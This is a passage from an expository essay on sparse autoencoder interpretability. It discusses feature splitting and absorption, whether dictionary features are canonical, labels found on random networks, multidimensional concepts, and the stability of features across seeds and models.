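Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ measures how well the features' activities agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². If c is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even for two features active on exactly the same inputs. To get the error down to 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87.

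Li used this error to predict which pairs would pass the output test, and was wrong for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting. A cosine of 0.7 therefore indicates that two features are related, but not that one could replace the other. The arithmetic also holds for GPT-2, but the pass rates may not, because they come from image networks.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose the dictionary size, and their choice affects which features they find. Bricken and colleagues' three base64 features, for example, replaced a single one in a smaller dictionary. This *feature splitting* makes the partition finer, but combining the parts still gives the broader category.

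*Feature absorption* does more harm because it makes a feature miss some members of its category. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a sparse feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction included a small component for "starts with S", and the feature was active strongly enough to supply about as much of that information as the main feature normally would.

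When the researchers removed the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was still using the information that the word starts with S, even though the feature that seemed to represent it did not activate.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, each with strength 1, and the penalty is 0.1 per unit of activity. Two separate features then have a total activity of 2 and a penalty of 0.2. A "short" feature that points along the sum of the two directions can rebuild the same activity alone with a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 0.14. Unlike the earlier duck feature, this change needs no extra place in the dictionary, because "short" already has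 a feature.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the sparse autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, it absorbed part of the other's direction. They also found absorption in every language-model sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Categories in nature often form this kind of hierarchy. Every dog is a mammal, so a "dog" feature could absorb part of a "mammal" feature, leaving the "mammal" feature active for most mammals but not for dogs. A zoologist who looked only at the "mammal" feature would think the model's category of mammals oddly excluded dogs, even if the model treated dogs as mammals.

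### Is any dictionary size the right one?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that small dictionaries are incomplete and that features in large ones are often not atomic.

To test completeness, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so it had been missing information. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", but the closest features in a dictionary half that size had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

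Researchers tested whether features were atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder represented each of the first's 49,152 directions using about four of its own 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

As with the zoo's ducks, the preference for sparsity can produce such combinations, even when the parts are independent. Instead of three features for colours and three for shapes, a large dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

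The second sparse autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may not be fully explained by its parts. A unit can also be real without being atomic, just as most accounts count water as a natural kind although it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. The evidence against uniqueness is stronger, because different dictionary sizes gave different combinations and the researchers found no principled way to choose between them.

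Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is one correct set of features. Suppose every representation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list of M "atoms", with at most K active at once. If the inputs combine the atoms in enough different ways, no other dictionary can describe every representation exactly with fewer than K active features. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M features needs at least 2K active features for some representations.

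In their example, someone often sees a tree next to a pavement and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they then need a second word that means "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would have worked just as well, and would also have let them describe a pavement on its own.

A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to include every atom. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A good enough dictionary with m features recovers atom i if

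pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. If larger dictionaries only split features more and more finely, the theory would be wrong.

The researchers tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in dictionaries of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Some broad categories also returned after splitting. The best single feature for strings that begin with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then more accurate again in the largest dictionaries.

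This dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries have as many features active at once as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active features. This could also explain some of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 dictionaries averaged between 35 and 44 active features at every size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg instead increased the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew.

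Allowing more active features can protect broad features from splitting, but it may also make a run with a different seed less likely to find the same dictionary. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 reduced the share of stable features from 62% to 50% and increased the share of unstable ones from 5% to 12%.

The theorems also describe only what would follow if representations were sparse sums of atoms, so they do not prove that atoms exist. The experiments support some of the predictions, but the 0.7 threshold for a match is as lenient here as in the comparisons between seeds.

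### Plausible labels from random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models of various sizes with sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, automatic labels for the features of random models scored about as well as those for trained ones.

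In a further control, the researchers replaced each token's usual embedding with a new random one every time the token occurred, and the scores fell close to chance. A plausible explanation is that text is already sparse. Most passages don't contain the word "serendipitous", for example, but when it does appear, even a random network responds to it in a recognisable way. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature for the word even though the network has learned nothing.

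This weakens the argument that an easily labelled feature is probably a product of training. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random networks, but their network had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also found a larger difference in small models than in large ones.

Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract than single words, whereas features in random models remained tied to one or a few tokens.

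When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but the automatic labels could still score well. Reappearing across seeds is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects learned structure than having a convincing label.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Suppose a model represents the twelve months as evenly spaced points on a circle, and all months are equally common. A sparse autoencoder could have three features that point towards January, May and September. It would represent March by activating January and May equally. Another autoencoder could have features for March, July and November, and represent January by activating November and March equally.

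The second set is the first rotated by 60 degrees. The rotation moves every month to the position of another month, so both sets have exactly the same loss. But no feature in one set matches a feature in the other, because even the closest two have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The January feature, for example, is active from October to April and the March feature from December to June. Since their loss is equal, both sets are conventional partitions.

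Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that concepts with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of sparse features. If so, we should expect different seeds to produce different sets. Leask and colleagues cite a real example of the circle, a group of GPT-2 features whose reconstructions of weekday names form a cycle.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The first group reappeared in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The sparse autoencoders still recovered much of the plane itself.

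Similarly, the unstable features in GPT-2 rarely reappear individually in other runs, but the *subspace* they span in one run (the set of all combinations of their directions) describes the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those of its own run. This has led to the view that the subspace, rather than the individual feature, is the real unit.

This is convincing for the months, because the circle belongs to the model but the choice of January or March as a starting point does not. The shared subspace is much less informative for GPT-2, because its effective size is about three-fifths of all the available dimensions. A subspace that large probably contains many different structures, and we can't identify them just from knowing that the subspace is reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

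The subspace view also makes it harder to experiment on single features. Li tried to reproduce the effect of removing one feature by removing a weighted combination of all the features in another dictionary. Among features without a close match, this worked for at most 11 pairs in any setting.

The months example shows why this can happen even if both dictionaries describe the same circle. For the input "March", the first dictionary's January feature is active and adds a component in the January direction. In the second dictionary, only the March feature is active, and changing its weight can't make it point towards January. The researcher would have to remove the whole plane instead.

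A concept can also need several features even when it varies along a single line. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats each concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and proves that a single feature of the basic kind can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates those inputs from all others.

Mild temperatures, for example, lie between cold and hot ones, so a single boundary leaves mild days on the same side as either the cold days or the hot ones. Two features, "not cold" and "not hot", would identify the mild days when both are active. A search through individual features would find no match for "mild", even though the dictionary could represent it perfectly by combining these two.

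### Features in other language models

Retraining a sparse autoencoder gives evidence about only one model. Bricken and colleagues had already found similar features in two small networks. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study that identified corresponding sparse features in language models with different architectures. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and others, who found that the spaces spanned by sparse features are similar across language models.

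As with different seeds, similar spaces do not guarantee similar individual features. Even when features match, the researchers' method may have produced the match. Li describes training one sparse autoencoder on several vision models at once, which aligns their concepts by design. The alignment is therefore weak evidence that the models had the same units beforehand.

Shared starting weights can also make features agree. One team reported that it could match features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind that every sparse autoencoder in the collection used had started from the same seed. They think the positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

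Changing the text used to train the sparse autoencoder avoids some of these problems. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries on five selections of text, including one with only Wikipedia-based datasets and one without any. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across pairs of dictionaries. At most 15% matched for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions with the most variance. But all the dictionaries in each comparison described the same model, so the result is better evidence that the features belong to that model than that other models would have them.

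### Making dictionaries more stable

Some kinds of sparse autoencoder are much less sensitive to the seed than others. For GPT-2, the original kind, which penalises total activity, produced 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones. The kind that keeps a fixed number of features active produced 52% stable features and 10% unstable ones. However, the original kind reconstructed the model's activity less accurately, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89%.

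Gerasimov and colleagues also combined features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and used those that had reappeared most often to initialize a new sparse autoencoder. After brief training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activity almost as well as an ordinary one. Other methods tie the features to examples in the data, or train them in a fixed order of importance. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the weights.

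A dictionary can be more stable without being more accurate. Any two runs would agree perfectly if we gave them the same seed, but their agreement would not be evidence about the model. Li cites a study that traced the stability of one of these methods to its starting point and to how researchers had measured stability. Pooling is less open to this objection because it takes features from runs with different seeds.

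### Stability and usefulness

Absorption may be one reason sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at recognising known concepts. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after results of this kind. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, no sparse autoencoder had single features that identified first letters as well as linear probes did. For example, the "starts with S" feature missed the word "short", which the linear probe for S recognised.

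Later work gives little reason to think that more data would solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues found that most practical scores changed little, or rose and fell irregularly, as the data grew from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Dictionary size may matter more. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg looked for the single feature that best matched a known category, such as a species, a city or the first letters of a word, average accuracy was highest in their two largest dictionaries. This is a reason to try larger dictionaries, but a probe trained on the same labels might still do better.

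Greater stability does not seem to make a dictionary much more useful. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary scored about as well as an ordinary one on standard benchmarks. This is unsurprising, because a researcher can use a feature to classify texts even if another run would not have found it.

### Stable features and real divisions

An unstable feature is good enough for someone who wants only a convenient description. Stability matters when a researcher claims that a model itself has a feature for legal language or for the letter S. The best candidates for such features are those that reappear across seeds and have the same effects when removed. Many features reappear, but far fewer may have the same effects.

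Even passing both tests would not be conclusive, because every run rewards sparsity. If merging "starts with S" into "short" always makes the features sparser, every seed may produce the same "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on "short". The runs would then agree because of the method, not because the model has such a unit. Researchers could check this by comparing sparse features with the results of a method that does not reward sparsity.

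Stability is much weaker evidence about the world. Paulo and Belrose's two runs on Pythia both had a feature for the percent sign, which is a human convention. The feature reappeared because the sign is common in text and the model represents it.

A feature for a natural kind may also fail to reappear. The unstable features in GPT-2 were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theorem guarantees recovery only for common atoms. Templeton and colleagues found that a large dictionary had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Whether beryllium gets a stable feature may therefore depend mainly on how often people write about it, which has no bearing on whether beryllium is a natural kind.
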